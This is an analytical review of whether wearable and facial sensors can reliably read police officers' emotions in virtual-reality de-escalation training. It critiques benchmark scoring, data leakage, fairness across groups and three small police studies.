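Cuve's team then reduced the ratings and signals to two dimensions, which captured a little over half of the variation. The second dimension consisted almost entirely of the bodily activity that matched neither rating. A classifier using both dimensions correctly identified whether a new example came from a negative, neutral or positive picture only about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, even though people's own ratings had helped to define the dimensions.

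Supporters of specificity can reasonably reply that photographs produce mild feelings, and that coherence may be stronger when someone is really afraid. If so, the signals would be most informative in the most intense scenarios and least informative in the quieter conversations that often decide whether de-escalation works.

The relations also differed considerably between people. For most participants, pupil size followed arousal more closely when they felt good, but for some it did so when they felt bad. A rule that fits the group may therefore be wrong for a particular officer.

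### Personal patterns in daily life

If people differ this much, a system might do better by learning each person's patterns separately. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience*, by Hoemann and colleagues, looked for such patterns outside the laboratory. Participants wore sensors as they went about their day. When their heart activity changed substantially while they were not moving, the system asked what they were feeling.

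A clustering program then grouped each person's episodes by their bodily signals alone. The number and kind of recurring patterns differed from person to person, and so did the feelings and emotion words that went with them, but some broad patterns recurred across people. The method could not detect emotions that left the heart rate unchanged, but it did not require researchers to choose one film to represent all fear.

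Siegel and colleagues also think one person may have several recurring bodily patterns for anger, each suited to a different kind of situation. To use these patterns, a training system would need many recordings of the same officer in different situations, each with an honest report of what he felt. A two-minute resting baseline before a scenario cannot provide that data.

### What both camps accept

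The two sides agree on several points. Constructionists accept that classifiers can perform better than chance and that emotions change the body, and Siegel's averages show clear increases in heart rate during anger and fear. Supporters of specificity accept that the pattern for one emotion can vary. Pasquini and colleagues describe their states as one possible manifestation of each emotion and expect a different amusing clip to produce a somewhat different state. They also acknowledge that meta-analyses have not found robust patterns for particular emotions. Kreibig co-wrote one of the analyses they cite, a 2022 review of positive emotions.

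Researchers still dispute whether better measurements would reveal a bodily core, or at least a family resemblance, shared by the varied instances of an emotion. Siegel and colleagues say that to be persuaded, they would need to see a highly similar pattern that recurs across situations, people and studies, and that appears in individual instances of the emotion. A vendor that claims to detect fear in any officer needs evidence of that recurrence, whichever theory is right.

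## How classifiers label emotions, and whether they work on new people and settings

A training system that flags an officer as "highly aroused" or "frustrated" usually relies on a classifier trained on labelled recordings. Published scores for emotion classifiers range from no better than guessing to almost perfect, and much of that variation comes from how researchers test them. A police agency needs to know how well a classifier works on people and situations that were not in its training data, where scores are often much lower.

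### From a raw trace to a label

Most systems follow the same steps, but the details vary because researchers usually build each pipeline from scratch for one set of signals and one application. *AffectEval* (2025) points out that researchers also have no standard way to compare the parts of these pipelines.

Software first cleans the data by filtering out noise and marking stretches that movement or a loose sensor has spoiled. Leaving these stretches in can lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, according to earlier work that Singh and colleagues cite, but they are hard to find. The team's detector flagged all the optical pulse data from nurses at work, which is plausible. But it also flagged all the data from people doing memory tests in a laboratory, and none in three other laboratory studies.

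The software then cuts the recording into windows and summarises each one as a list of numbers called features. Singh's team used 15 features from skin conductance, such as the number and size of responses, and 36 from the optical pulse, mostly measures of heart-rate variability. A window can be too short to measure some features. In *Emotion Recognition from Physiological Signals Using Machine Learning Algorithms*, Site, Lohiranta and Lipping (2026) cut their ECG recordings into ten-second windows and calculated the power of heart-rate waves that last between 25 seconds and five minutes. No window contained even half of one such wave.

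Next, the developer normalises the data to put different people on a common scale. The developer then combines the signals, most simply by joining their features into one long list. More signals don't always help. In FEEL, the benchmark that Singh's team built, skin conductance alone gave the best arousal score on 12 of the 19 datasets.

During training, the program adjusts its rule until its answers match the reference labels as well as possible. A random forest, for instance, builds many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and combines their votes. The program usually scores each permitted label, and the display shows the label with the highest score. If the only permitted labels are "high arousal" and "low arousal", the program will still assign one of them to an officer whose wristband has slipped off, unless the developer has added a way to withhold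 an answer.

### How a person's own data leak into the test

Suppose an officer is angry for one minute and the software cuts that minute into six windows. If the researcher shuffles the windows from all the officers and sets aside a random fifth for testing, most of the test windows will closely resemble a training window from the same officer with the same label. The classifier can then score well by matching similar windows, without having learned anything about anger that applies to another officer.

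This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test gets into training. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) cites a review by Kapoor and Narayanan that found leakage in at least 294 papers from 17 disciplines.

A subject-independent test avoids it by keeping all data from the people used for testing out of training. The most common version, according to *A Survey on Physiological Signal Based Emotion Recognition* (2022), is leave-one-subject-out. The researcher trains on everyone except one person, tests on that person, repeats this for each person and averages the results.

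*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example using brain recordings from 30 people, each cut into 20 segments. When the segments were split at random between training and testing, the classifier was 97.0 per cent accurate. When it was tested only on people left out of training, accuracy fell to 71.0 per cent, ranging from 50 to 95 per cent for individuals. This is an extreme case, because all of a person's segments belonged to the same class, so the classifier could get the answer by recognising the person. But *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (2024) also reports, across six datasets, very high accuracy on new samples from people in the training data and chance-level accuracy on new people.

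Developers often stop training when the classifier's score peaks. If they measure that score on the test person, they partly fit the classifier to that person, which is a subtler form of leakage. *The role of data partitioning* (2025) compares this practice with a nested test, in which developers use a different person's data to decide when to stop.

The effect is sometimes small. In *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), which covers recordings of blood oxygen in the brain, replacing shuffled samples with continuous blocks of time lowered average accuracy only from 59.9 to 58.6 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. But both splits used the same people for training and testing, so the comparison gives little indication of how much accuracy would fall on new people.

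### Normalising with data from later in the session

Even a test on people the classifier was not trained on can give it information that a live system would not have. Singh's team, for example, scaled each feature from 0 to 1 within each person, which requires that person's whole recording.

Suppose an officer's skin conductance stays between 3 and 4 µS for the first two minutes and later climbs to 8. At two minutes, a live system would scale a reading of 4 to 1.0 because it is the highest so far. After the session, the same reading would scale to 0.2. A classifier trained on values like 0.2 could badly misread the live value. This matters most if a virtual character is supposed to react to the officer's state during the scenario.

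In a debrief the whole recording is available, but the scaling still depends on the session containing both calm and alarm. Laboratory studies often ensure this by giving everyone the same rest periods and stress tasks, but an uneventful patrol exercise might include no alarm. A developer could scale against an opening baseline or earlier sessions instead, but would then have to retest the classifier, because the published score was measured with the original method.

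### What an F1 score can hide

Researchers often report an F1 score instead of accuracy. It combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 65 of 100 segments are "high arousal", a useless classifier that labels every segment "high" has a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 1, so its F1 for "high" is 1.3/1.65, or 0.79. In general, if p is the share of segments in a class, labelling every segment with that class gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p).

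The same classifier never identifies a "low" segment, so its F1 for "low" is 0, and its macro-averaged F1, the mean of the two classes' scores, is 0.39. A classifier that correctly labels 80 per cent of the segments in each class scores 0.84 for "high" and 0.74 for "low", which average to 0.79. An F1 of 0.79 can therefore describe either a fairly good classifier or one that does not use the sensor data, depending on how the researcher calculated it.

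### The FEEL benchmark

FEEL is the broadest test so far of emotion recognition from skin conductance and optical pulse signals. Singh and colleagues ran 16 kinds of model on 19 public datasets, using either signal or both, and no one appeared in both the training and test data. They reported arousal and valence separately, which gives 114 comparisons across the datasets and signal choices.

Seven of the 16 were versions of a pretrained model that had learned to match signals to written descriptions of feelings, using data from 37 people who watched virtual-reality videos. The team tested the model without further training and after training it on up to half of each new dataset. These versions came first in 71 of the 114 comparisons.

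The table gives the best score for each of seven datasets, regardless of which model and signal produced it. The "constant" columns, calculated from the benchmark's class counts, show the result a classifier would get if it always chose the class that the score measures.

| Dataset | Situation | Arousal, best | Arousal, constant | Valence, best | Valence, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD | Reading, funny clips, stress test, meditation | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
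| ForDigitStress | Simulated job interviews | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| ScientISST MOVE | Lifting, greeting, jumping, running | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| VERBIO | Public speaking | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Dapper | Daily life | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| NURSE | Hospital work | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| CASE | Video clips | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

About 90 per cent of the Dapper segments belong to one valence class, so naming that class every time would score slightly higher than the 0.94 for valence. On ADARP, a small dataset from people with alcohol use disorder, the best valence model for skin conductance got 3 of 17 segments right. Its F1 of 0.30 is what it would get by giving the rarer answer every time.

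The F1 scores are calculated in different ways, some for one class only and others probably as an average over both. On LAUREATE, a dataset from university classes, the pretrained model had an accuracy of 26.13 per cent for arousal and an F1 of 0.000. Exactly 26.13 per cent of the segments are "low arousal", so the model evidently labelled every segment "low" and the F1 score counts only "high". An average over both classes would have been 0.21. On ForDigitStress, where 86 per cent of segments are "high", Singh and colleagues report an F1 of 0.49 for a neural network with 75 per cent accuracy. If that score counted only "high", it would have to be about 0.83 or more, so it is probably an average. Comparing the two kinds of score favours the pretrained models whenever the counted class is common, which may explain some of their 71 wins. The constant columns are also too strict a comparison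 for any score that is an average.

The 0.98 result for valence on WESAD does not have this problem, because the classes are balanced and accuracy was 98 per cent on people the model had not seen. However, FEEL's labelling matches each combination of arousal and valence to just one of the four tasks, so a classifier could succeed by telling guided breathing from giving a speech. FEEL also labelled neutral reading as unpleasant, on the grounds that participants might have been nervous about what came next.

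The weak results also have problems. For arousal on CASE, the best model averaged 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.48 across people, so it scored near 1 for some and near 0 for others. The 0.62 for valence on NURSE may be a copying error, because the supplement lists exactly the same accuracy and F1 for another dataset. The best scores on NURSE were 0.39 from the optical sensor and 0.38 from both signals together. Copying may also have affected WESAD's arousal scores from skin conductance, which match those of a memory-test dataset almost digit for digit across nine models.

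Choosing the best model for each dataset after seeing the results raises the scores further. Suppose 16 models all have a true score of 0.60, and chance moves each measured score up or down by about 0.05. If the errors are independent, the highest score will average about 0.69. Real models share some errors, so the increase would be smaller, but an agency that has to choose one model before training starts should still expect a lower score than the published best. Scores can vary widely between models, as they did for valence on WESAD, where four kinds of neural network using the same features from both signals scored 0.98, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.34.

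The team also balanced some datasets with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rarer class by blending real ones. This is safe if done after the split and only on the training data, but doing it earlier can blend training and test examples, leaking information about the test set into training. The 0.99 for ForDigitStress came from a random forest after SMOTE. Another table in the paper gives 0.28 for a random forest trained and tested on ForDigitStress with the optical signal.

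### Moving to another setting, device or kind of label

Singh's team also trained models on one group of datasets and tested them on another. They compared laboratory, semi-realistic and real-life settings, then kinds of device, then kinds of reference label. These are some of the best results:

| Trained on | Tested on | Measure | Best F1 | Accuracy | F1, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real life | Laboratory | Valence | 0.79 | 67% | 0.69 |
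| Laboratory | Real life | Valence | 0.76 | 63% | 0.83 |
| Semi-realistic | Real life | Valence | 0.88 | 80% | 0.83 |
| Empatica E4 | Custom wristband | Valence | 0.82 | 71% | 0.95 |
| Self-reports | Expert ratings | Arousal | 0.87 | 79% | 0.92 |
| Stimulus labels | Expert ratings | Valence | 0.87 | 80% | 0.85 |
| Expert ratings | Self-reports | Valence | 0.76 | 62% | 0.76 |

The paper describes several of these results as strong generalisation, but the model beats the constant answer in only three of the seven rows. The "custom wristband" group contains only Dapper, and the "expert ratings" group contains only ForDigitStress, so the effect of the device or the labels cannot be separated from other features of each study. Transfer from the E4 wristband to laboratory equipment was poor, with a best score of 0.62 for valence and 0.58 for arousal.

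The real-life models scored 0.79 on laboratory data, but when trained on three real-life datasets and tested on the fourth, their best score was only 0.49. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of real-life data. Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring, since the 0.49 appears to be an average over both classes and the 0.79 does not. Accuracy was 67 per cent on the laboratory data and 54 per cent on the real-life data.

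The 0.79 may also belong to a different test. One valence class makes up about 53 per cent of the laboratory data and 66 per cent of the semi-realistic data. Random forests trained on real-life data had similar accuracies, at 53 and 64 per cent. The pretrained models using skin conductance show the reverse pattern, which suggests that someone swapped the two test groups. If so, the 0.79 came from semi-realistic data, where always giving the same answer also scores 0.79. A similar swap certainly happened elsewhere. The main paper reports a valence score of 0.73 on the E4 for models trained on laboratory devices, but the supplement lists that score under models trained on the custom wristband and gives the laboratory ones at most 0.58.

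FEEL is still useful because it includes weak results and gives enough detail for readers to find these problems. But it does not show that a classifier can keep its accuracy in a new setting.

### Recent tests on new people

In a cleaner test, Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski (*Take it Personally*, 2026) trained a neural network on more than two million unlabelled ten-second windows of pulse data from people wearing smartwatches in daily life. They then used it for two tasks with people who were not in the training data, and scored both tasks with macro-averaged F1.

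The network was good at recognising physical activity. It scored 0.90 at telling seated tasks from treadmill sessions, and 0.64 at distinguishing seven activities, where guessing scored 0.14. Although the signal was clear enough to show what people were doing, the models did about as well as random guessing at telling whether a new wearer had felt an intense emotion. They scored between 0.45 and 0.48 on 24 new people, and guessing scored 0.46.

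A model trained only on the wearer's own earlier days did a little better, at 0.54 against 0.49 for guessing. The improvement was statistically reliable, and pretraining on other people did not increase it. *Emotion Recognition with Minimal Wearable Sensing* (2025), which uses only the ECG, also favours personal models and attributes the lower accuracy of general models to differences between people. Even this small advantage requires days or weeks of self-reports from each officer.

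The smartwatch test was hard partly because an earlier classifier often triggered the questions about people's feelings, so many of the "no" answers came from moments when their bodily signals already resembled emotion. The models also had only one signal, and a ten-second window may miss a slower reaction.

Site and colleagues had better sensors and an easier setting. Twenty-two people watched nine film clips in a quiet room while electrodes recorded their heart activity and skin conductance. The best models chose the correct one of four emotion groups about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for guessing from how common each group was. With nine emotions, accuracy fell to 34 per cent. The procedure the paper describes balances the emotions between the training and test data but allows the same person's data to appear in both, so accuracy on new people could well be lower.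 Accuracy for the four groups rose to 88 per cent when the models also received the participants' own ratings of valence and arousal, but those ratings nearly reveal the correct group because valence and arousal define the groups.

### Skin tone, ancestry, age and culture

A classifier can do well on average and still fail more often for some groups, sometimes because the sensor works less well on them. Kunc and colleagues warn that optical sensors may perform worse on darker skin, which absorbs more light, but they did not test this. They also excluded people with a body mass index of 30 or more because the signal was too poor, so their results do not cover heavier officers. In the driving simulator study by van Elburg and colleagues, skin tone was among the factors that made camera-based facial software fail on some people. Facial electrodes do not depend on light, but their readings may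 still be less accurate for some groups.

*Structural inequities contribute to racial/ethnic differences in neurophysiological tone* measured skin conductance in people who had experienced trauma. Black participants had an average resting level 0.69 standard deviations lower than White participants, while Hispanic participants did not differ detectably from either group. When participants learned that one signal meant a threat, the researchers found no difference between the groups in the size of their responses. A fixed threshold for raw levels could therefore give different results for Black and White officers, which is another reason to use a personal baseline. The study did not test a classifier, and it could have missed a small difference in responses.

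Missing data could also cause unequal treatment if a system fails more often for one group. In *Adverse Childhood Experiences Underlie Race‐Related Differences in Neural Reactivity to Stress*, skin conductance responses were unusable for 70 of 301 people, 63 of them because the signal was too weak. The people with missing data did not differ significantly from the rest in family income, neighbourhood disadvantage or exposure to violence. This is mildly reassuring about those three factors, but the study recorded people in a brain scanner, not during police training.

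FEEL includes transfer tests by sex and age. For arousal, models trained on one sex scored 0.50 to 0.56 on the other, about the same as on their own. For valence, they scored 0.69 to 0.71 on the other sex and only 0.47 to 0.55 on their own. A model trained on one sex is unlikely to work better on the other, so the two sets of scores are probably different kinds of F1. Always giving the same answer would score about 0.72. The age results are similar, with valence scores of 0.67 to 0.73 across age groups and 0.48 to 0.57 within them. The younger group was 18 to 25 and the older group was everyone over 25, so the test can't show whether a model trained on students works for a 50-year-old sergeant.

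These experiments also do not measure how often a single model makes mistakes about each group, which matters most for fairness. A developer could measure this by testing one fixed model on enough people from every group and reporting each group's false alarms and missed cases separately.

Culture may affect both the body's response and the words people use to describe it. All participants in the smartwatch study had the same nationality and language, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out culture and health. The large video study by Cowen, Keltner and colleagues suggests that facial patterns transfer to some extent between world regions, but it didn't record what people felt, so it can't show that a classifier identifies feelings equally well in each region.

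### Officers who move, talk and carry equipment

None of FEEL's datasets includes people in body armour handling an armed encounter. The closest match for the talking part of de-escalation is ForDigitStress, in which people answered difficult questions in a simulated job interview by video call. One pretrained model using skin conductance identified high arousal in new people with 91 per cent accuracy, modestly better than the 86 per cent from always answering "high". Trained psychologists had assigned the labels after watching the interviews. In VERBIO, where people gave speeches, the best arousal score was almost the same as the score from always giving the same answer.

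Results from moving people are harder to use because of how Singh's team labelled the data. In ScientISST MOVE, they labelled running and jumping as unpleasant and greeting someone as pleasant, all with high arousal. In a cycling dataset, they labelled the first two sprints as pleasant and the later ones as unpleasant. A model that scores well on these labels may only have learned to recognise exercise, which the smartwatch network could also do.

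A convincing test for police training would keep movement and speech the same while changing the emotional content. Officers could climb the same stairs and have conversations of similar length on a harmless call and a threatening one. The developer would fix the model and its normalisation before testing it on officers and scenarios that were not used to train it. If the model flagged both calls equally often, the developer would know that it was detecting stair climbing or talking.

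## Police studies that read officers' emotions in de-escalation training

Three projects have recorded these signals for de-escalation training, but none has run such a test. One recorded ten serving officers in the United States, and another recorded eleven in Canada. For the third, the German prototype, developers at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin tested its readings of emotion and arousal on ordinary volunteers.

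### Ten officers in Virginia

An instructor at a Virginia police department offered the American session to officers with SWAT (special weapons and tactics) training, partly because they were already coming in for tactical training that day. Ten men took part. Eight were trainers, and six had experience with mental health crises.

Muñoz and colleagues equipped each officer with a headset, motion trackers, a replica handgun and a belt that could give electric shocks to simulate an attack. The officer then entered a space 15 metres square, where a live actor in similar equipment played a man in crisis. In the story, intruders had broken into the man's home a few weeks earlier, and he now had symptoms of post-traumatic stress, had taken cannabis and believed the intruders were back. The actor calmed down if the officer listened, reassured him or offered choices, and became more agitated if the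 officer shouted, interrupted or drew his gun.

Each officer first stood still in full equipment for three minutes to provide a baseline. The scenario that followed lasted 7 to 12 minutes. Average heart rate rose from 89 beats a minute at baseline to 105 in the scenario, and average SDNN rose from 41 to 69 ms. Both increases were statistically significant. RMSSD and the LF/HF ratio did not change significantly.

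The increase in heart rate is believable, but the officers stood silently for the baseline and walked and talked during the scenario, so the design cannot show how much of the increase came from stress.

The increase in SDNN is harder to interpret. Muñoz's team attributes it to shifting activity in both branches of the autonomic nervous system, but SDNN also rises with drift in heart rate and with longer recordings, and the scenario was at least twice as long as the baseline. A steady fall in heart rate from about 126 to 90 beats a minute would be roughly enough to produce the whole increase. RMSSD, which is much less sensitive to drift, showed no detectable change. The session ended when the officer had calmed the man or after 12 minutes, so officers who struggled would tend to have longer recordings, which could raise their SDNN a little.

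Most of the skin conductance data were unusable. The researchers suspect that Wi-Fi from the motion-capture cameras interfered with the wristbands. Only officers 2 and 7 had usable recordings, and their conductance rose throughout the scenario. The researchers interpret this as sympathetic activation by a persistent stressor. Heat may also have contributed, since the officers were moving in SWAT uniforms.

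The study did not collect ratings of how stressed, afraid or angry the officers felt. One questionnaire covered the quality of the virtual reality and any sickness it caused. In another, the officers generally agreed that physiological monitoring would be useful in training, but they answered it before the session, so it measures their expectations of the technology.

### The DePICT observer scale

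The study used an observer scale, the De-escalating Persons in Crisis Competencies Tool (DePICT), to measure officers' skill. People with experience of mental illness, clinicians, police instructors and others helped to design it. It has 14 items, each scored from 0 (absent) to 3 (proficient), for a maximum of 42. Some items concern safety, such as containing risks and giving the person space. Others cover tone of voice, body language, respectful wording, active listening, recognising signs of mental illness, and working with the person towards a solution. For one item, the rater has to judge from the officer's behaviour whether he regulates his own arousal.

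People who score well on some of the scale's items tend to score well on the others (Cronbach's alpha was 0.89 among 63 people). This does not show that two raters would give the same officer the same score. In Virginia, a researcher who had helped to develop the scale rated the officers from video. Commanders who watched the sessions also filled in the scale, but Muñoz and colleagues do not report how closely the two sets of ratings agreed.

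The ten officers averaged 26.5 points. They did best at expressing concern, validating the man's emotions and managing risk, and worst at using time and distance, making a human connection and using respectful language.

### Officers who drew their guns

Five of the ten officers (1, 3, 4, 8 and 9) drew their guns. Muñoz and colleagues reported that these officers had stronger sympathetic and parasympathetic responses than the other five, whose more balanced response suggested better stress regulation and cognitive function. They called this difference a "Defensive Dynamics Dichotomy".

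The main physiological evidence is a chart of each group's average SDNN, RMSSD and LF/HF. The researchers reversed the LF/HF axis so that a higher value on any measure would indicate better stress management. They report no statistical test of the differences between groups. The officers who drew had higher RMSSD, which on this chart should indicate better stress management, but the researchers interpret it as a strong parasympathetic response after a fight-or-flight reaction. Their case that the other group regulated stress better therefore depends heavily on LF/HF, which the field's guidelines reject as an index of balance between the sympathetic and parasympathetic branches.

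They also interpret LF/HF in both directions. They associate drawing a gun with more sympathetic activation, which they pair first with a higher ratio and later, in the same discussion, with "a lower LF/HF ratio". Either result could therefore have supported the dichotomy.

Two other parts of the claim have no supporting data. The researchers write that officers who took defensive action had increased skin conductance, but both usable recordings came from officers who did not draw. The study also did not test cognitive function.

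Officers who kept their guns holstered scored slightly higher on de-escalation skill, averaging 27.6 points on DePICT (standard deviation 6.5) compared with 25.4 (standard deviation 5.7) for those who drew. A t-test gives a p-value of about 0.6, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 7 points in favour of the officers who drew to 11 points in favour of those who did not. If the true difference were 2.2 points, a study would need about 120 officers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

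The holstered group's lead comes from two men, Officers 5 and 6, who scored 34 each. The other three in the group must have averaged 23.3, below the average of the officers who drew.

Muñoz's team considers officers 5 and 6 the best performers because they combined high DePICT scores with relatively high heart-rate variability. But officer 6 had one of the three highest heart rates in the study. He would therefore have scored poorly in a training system that measured calm by heart rate and well in one that used variability.

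The individual DePICT items do not fit the dichotomy well either. Officers who drew scored slightly higher on self-regulation, even though the physiological data supposedly showed that they managed stress less well. They also scored slightly higher on managing risk and recognising mental health problems. The other group scored higher on body language, respectful language and active listening. With five officers in each group, a one-point change in one officer's score moves the group's average on an item by 0.2, so some differences among the 14 items are likely to be chance.

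Even a large, statistically reliable difference would leave the cause unclear. The researchers averaged heart-rate variability over the whole session, so they cannot tell whether it changed before or after an officer drew his gun. Drawing also involves movement, and it made the actor more agitated, which made the encounter harder for the officer. Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established the order of events. They also note that SWAT officers may respond differently from the patrol officers for whom the scenario was written.

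### Eleven officers in Canada

The Canadian researchers added facial electrodes. Eleven active-duty officers wore an emteqPRO mask and an EmotiBit sensor while they dealt with a virtual person with symptoms of early psychosis. The officer's actions could escalate or de-escalate the encounter. The researchers compared the start of the scenario, the moment at the door, and the action or resolution that followed.

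Activity in the orbicularis oculi (around the eye) and the zygomaticus (in the cheek) differed significantly between events and was higher at the door than at baseline. This suggests that the mask can detect changes linked to events in a police scenario, which the earlier film-clip studies could not show. The changes may not have been emotional, because officers usually speak at a door and may also smile or squint.

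The muscles that raise the brows (frontalis) and lower them (corrugator) were more active during escalation and in encounters that went badly, but there was no statistical evidence that these increases were more than chance. The lack of evidence is unfortunate because the corrugator has the best support as a measure of unpleasant feeling.

In the de-escalation version, the valence scores of officers who drew their weapons clustered more in the negative part of the scale, while the other officers' scores ranged more widely. But the researchers derived valence from the facial signals, so the finding is about muscle activity, and an officer aiming a weapon may be frowning from concentration.

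The heart and skin results resemble those from Virginia. Heart rate was significantly higher in the scenario than at baseline, and skin conductance rose in most officers. Officers with high de-escalation scores also seemed to have healthier patterns of heart-rate variability. This link is worth following up, but with only eleven officers, it could easily have arisen by chance. The researchers describe their findings as exploratory.

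### The German test of facial expressions

The German prototype is more ambitious because it is designed to identify specific emotions. Nierula and colleagues report a macro-averaged F1 score of 51 per cent for seven categories: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise, disgust and neutral. Random guessing would be right about 14 per cent of the time.

This figure comes from an experiment with imitated expressions. In *Occlusion-Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition in VR*, Nierula, Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues (2026) fitted 20 volunteers with a headset and the emteqPRO mask, and filmed the lower half of their faces with three cameras. The volunteers saw the name of an emotion for two seconds, then a photograph of someone expressing it for six. The researchers asked them to feel the emotion first and then copy the expression. The reference label was the emotion category of the photograph,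 so a volunteer who copied an angry face was labelled angry even if they felt bored.

Here are the main results on people who were not in the training data:

| Input | Accuracy | Macro-averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-face video, off-the-shelf software | 16% | 0.10 |
| Lower-face video, model trained on this dataset | 40% | 0.41 |
| Facial EMG alone | 46% | 0.43 |
| Video and EMG, best version | 50% | 0.51 |
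| Video and EMG, same network with simpler EMG features | 38% | 0.36 |

Much of the rise from 16 per cent to about 50 comes from training the video model on this kind of recording. Comparing video alone (0.41) with video plus electrodes (0.51) is a fairer measure of what the electrodes add. The last row shows that combining the signals can also give a worse result than either one alone.

The test set contained only two people. The best model scored 0.66 for one and 0.36 for the other, so the average is a poor guide to how well it would work on a third. The dataset's 35,649 samples come from only 700 performances, 35 by each volunteer, so it is much smaller than it seems. The software cut each performance into 17 overlapping windows and paired each window with three camera images, which gives about 51 samples per performance. The test score for each emotion depends on ten performances, five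 from each of the two people.

Accuracy varied greatly between emotions:

| Expression | Correctly recognised by the best model |
|---|---|
| Surprise | 84% |
| Happiness | 75% |
| Neutral | 51% |
| Fear | 49% |
| Sadness | 49% |
| Anger | 23% |
| Disgust | 21% |

The model often mistook anger for fear or sadness, even though the volunteers were deliberately making strong expressions and had no need to talk.

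The team had no reliable way to choose the best model before the final test. It compared models on validation data from the same 18 people it had used for training, and several scored about 0.95. The model with the highest validation score, 0.952, scored only 0.29 on the two new people, while the model that scored 0.51 on them had ranked third in validation, at 0.946. Nierula and colleagues acknowledge that sharing people between training and validation probably inflated the validation scores, and they call for larger studies that keep the groups separate.

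### The personal-space experiment

The prototype's arousal readings are based on a separate experiment. Nierula, Lafci and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Physiological Responses to Proxemic and Facial Threats in Virtual Avatar Interactions*, had a virtual character walk slowly towards each participant, who said "stop" when it came uncomfortably close. On average, participants stopped it at 147 cm. In the main trials, the character started 8 metres away, walked towards the participant and stopped for five seconds, either outside the participant's limit or at about a third of that distance, which was less than half a metre for the average person. Its face was neutral or angry, and each of the four combinations of distance and expression occurred 15 times.

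Participants felt more discomfort when the character stood too close and when it looked angry. Each bodily measure showed only one of these effects. While the character was standing still, skin conductance responses averaged 3.30 standardised units when it was too close and 1.98 when it was not. RMSSD, a measure of heart rate variability, was about 4 ms lower with the angry face than with the neutral one.

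Nierula and colleagues conclude that skin conductance and heart signals capture different aspects of an encounter. That may be right, but the experiment is too small to show it. The skin conductance analysis included 12 people and the heart analysis 14, so either could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also did not directly test whether the two signals responded differently.

Another weakness of the RMSSD result is that the analysis combined the five seconds before the character approached with the five seconds after it stopped. The result therefore does not show that variability fell when the angry face came close.

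Each five-second window contained about seven heartbeats. The team averaged 15 windows for each combination to reduce the noise, which is reasonable in an experiment, but the prototype calculates RMSSD from one window at a time. An officer in training does not face the same moment 15 times, and he would probably react less if he did. The participants' discomfort fell with repetition, and they let the character come closer as the session went on.

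### How four cues become "frustration"

The case of the officer who seems frustrated with an agitated citizen is hypothetical, but it shows how Nierula and colleagues intend to combine the signals. It uses four cues:

| Cue | Label | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The officer says "du" | Informal | 68% accuracy in a pilot with 20 police officers |
| His voice is louder than 8 sone, a unit of perceived loudness | High loudness | Loudness measured in the same pilot, without a test of what it reveals about emotion |
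| He crosses his arms and shifts his weight back | Defensive posture | 82 to 88% accuracy at recognising gestures |
| His skin conductance response is 1.5 times baseline | Elevated arousal | The personal-space experiment |

The system adds context from the scenario before it interprets the combination as frustration. This context includes, for example, that the citizen is not a native German speaker and that the conversation was already tense.

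None of the four labels is an emotion. The example does not use the facial classifier, which could not have identified frustration anyway because its seven categories do not include it. The team reports no test of whether any part of the system can recognise frustration.

The same cues could have an explanation other than frustration. The officer may speak simply and loudly because he thinks the citizen does not understand him. He may lean back to give the citizen more room, which is often good practice. Speaking loudly takes some effort, which could contribute to the skin conductance response. The four cues may therefore share one cause, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence of frustration than it seems.

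The labels can also be wrong. If the formality label is right 68 per cent of the time, the posture label is right 85 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, both will be right only about 58 per cent of the time. Interpreting what the labels mean can introduce further errors.

A mistake could also affect the rest of the scenario. The virtual citizen backs off in response to the supposed frustration, and the system then waits about five seconds before it adapts again. If the officer was not frustrated, seeing the citizen back off for no obvious reason could well frustrate him. The trainer might then see real frustration in the recording, which the system had helped to cause.

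The prototype has a better basis for predicting how other people will react to an officer. The researchers identified 19 gestures from the literature and interviews with police trainers, then asked 600 German residents how each gesture might escalate or calm an encounter in ten scenarios. These ratings cannot show what an officer feels. But he can learn from them that crossed arms may look hostile, which may be more useful for de-escalation than knowing whether he was frustrated.

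Nierula and colleagues advise against using the system to evaluate officers or treating its output as objective. They warn that overconfident interpretations could attribute aggression or poor communication to someone who showed neither. This caution is in tension with the paper's introduction, which presents a lack of objective feedback as a weakness of existing training. It fits their results much better, because the system cannot yet resolve contradictory signals, such as a relaxed posture with high arousal, and the team has not tested whether it improves training.

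### Feasibility and validity

The three projects provide reasonable evidence that researchers can record some of these signals during realistic training. In Virginia, the chest straps recorded heart data from all ten officers while they walked and talked in full equipment. The Canadian study suggests that facial electrodes can also work in a police scenario. Skin conductance is less dependable. Only two of the ten wristbands in Virginia produced usable data, and the German laboratory could analyse responses from only 12 of its original 20 volunteers, even though they wore electrodes on their fingers and were told to stand still.

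They provide much less evidence that the readings are valid. This is what each set of recordings had for comparison:

| Recordings | People | What the researchers compared them with |
|---|---|---|
| Heart and skin, Virginia | 10 officers | Baseline, drawing a gun, DePICT scores |
| Face, heart and skin, Canada | 11 officers | Events, outcomes, de-escalation skill |
| Face, Germany | 20 volunteers | The expression they were copying |
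| Heart and skin, Germany | 16 volunteers | The character's distance and expression, discomfort ratings |

Only the last row includes people's own ratings of a feeling during the experiment, and those people were not officers in a police scenario. They rated discomfort, which does not distinguish fear from anger or embarrassment. The police results show that officers' bodies respond to this kind of training, but not that a system can tell which emotion an officer feels.

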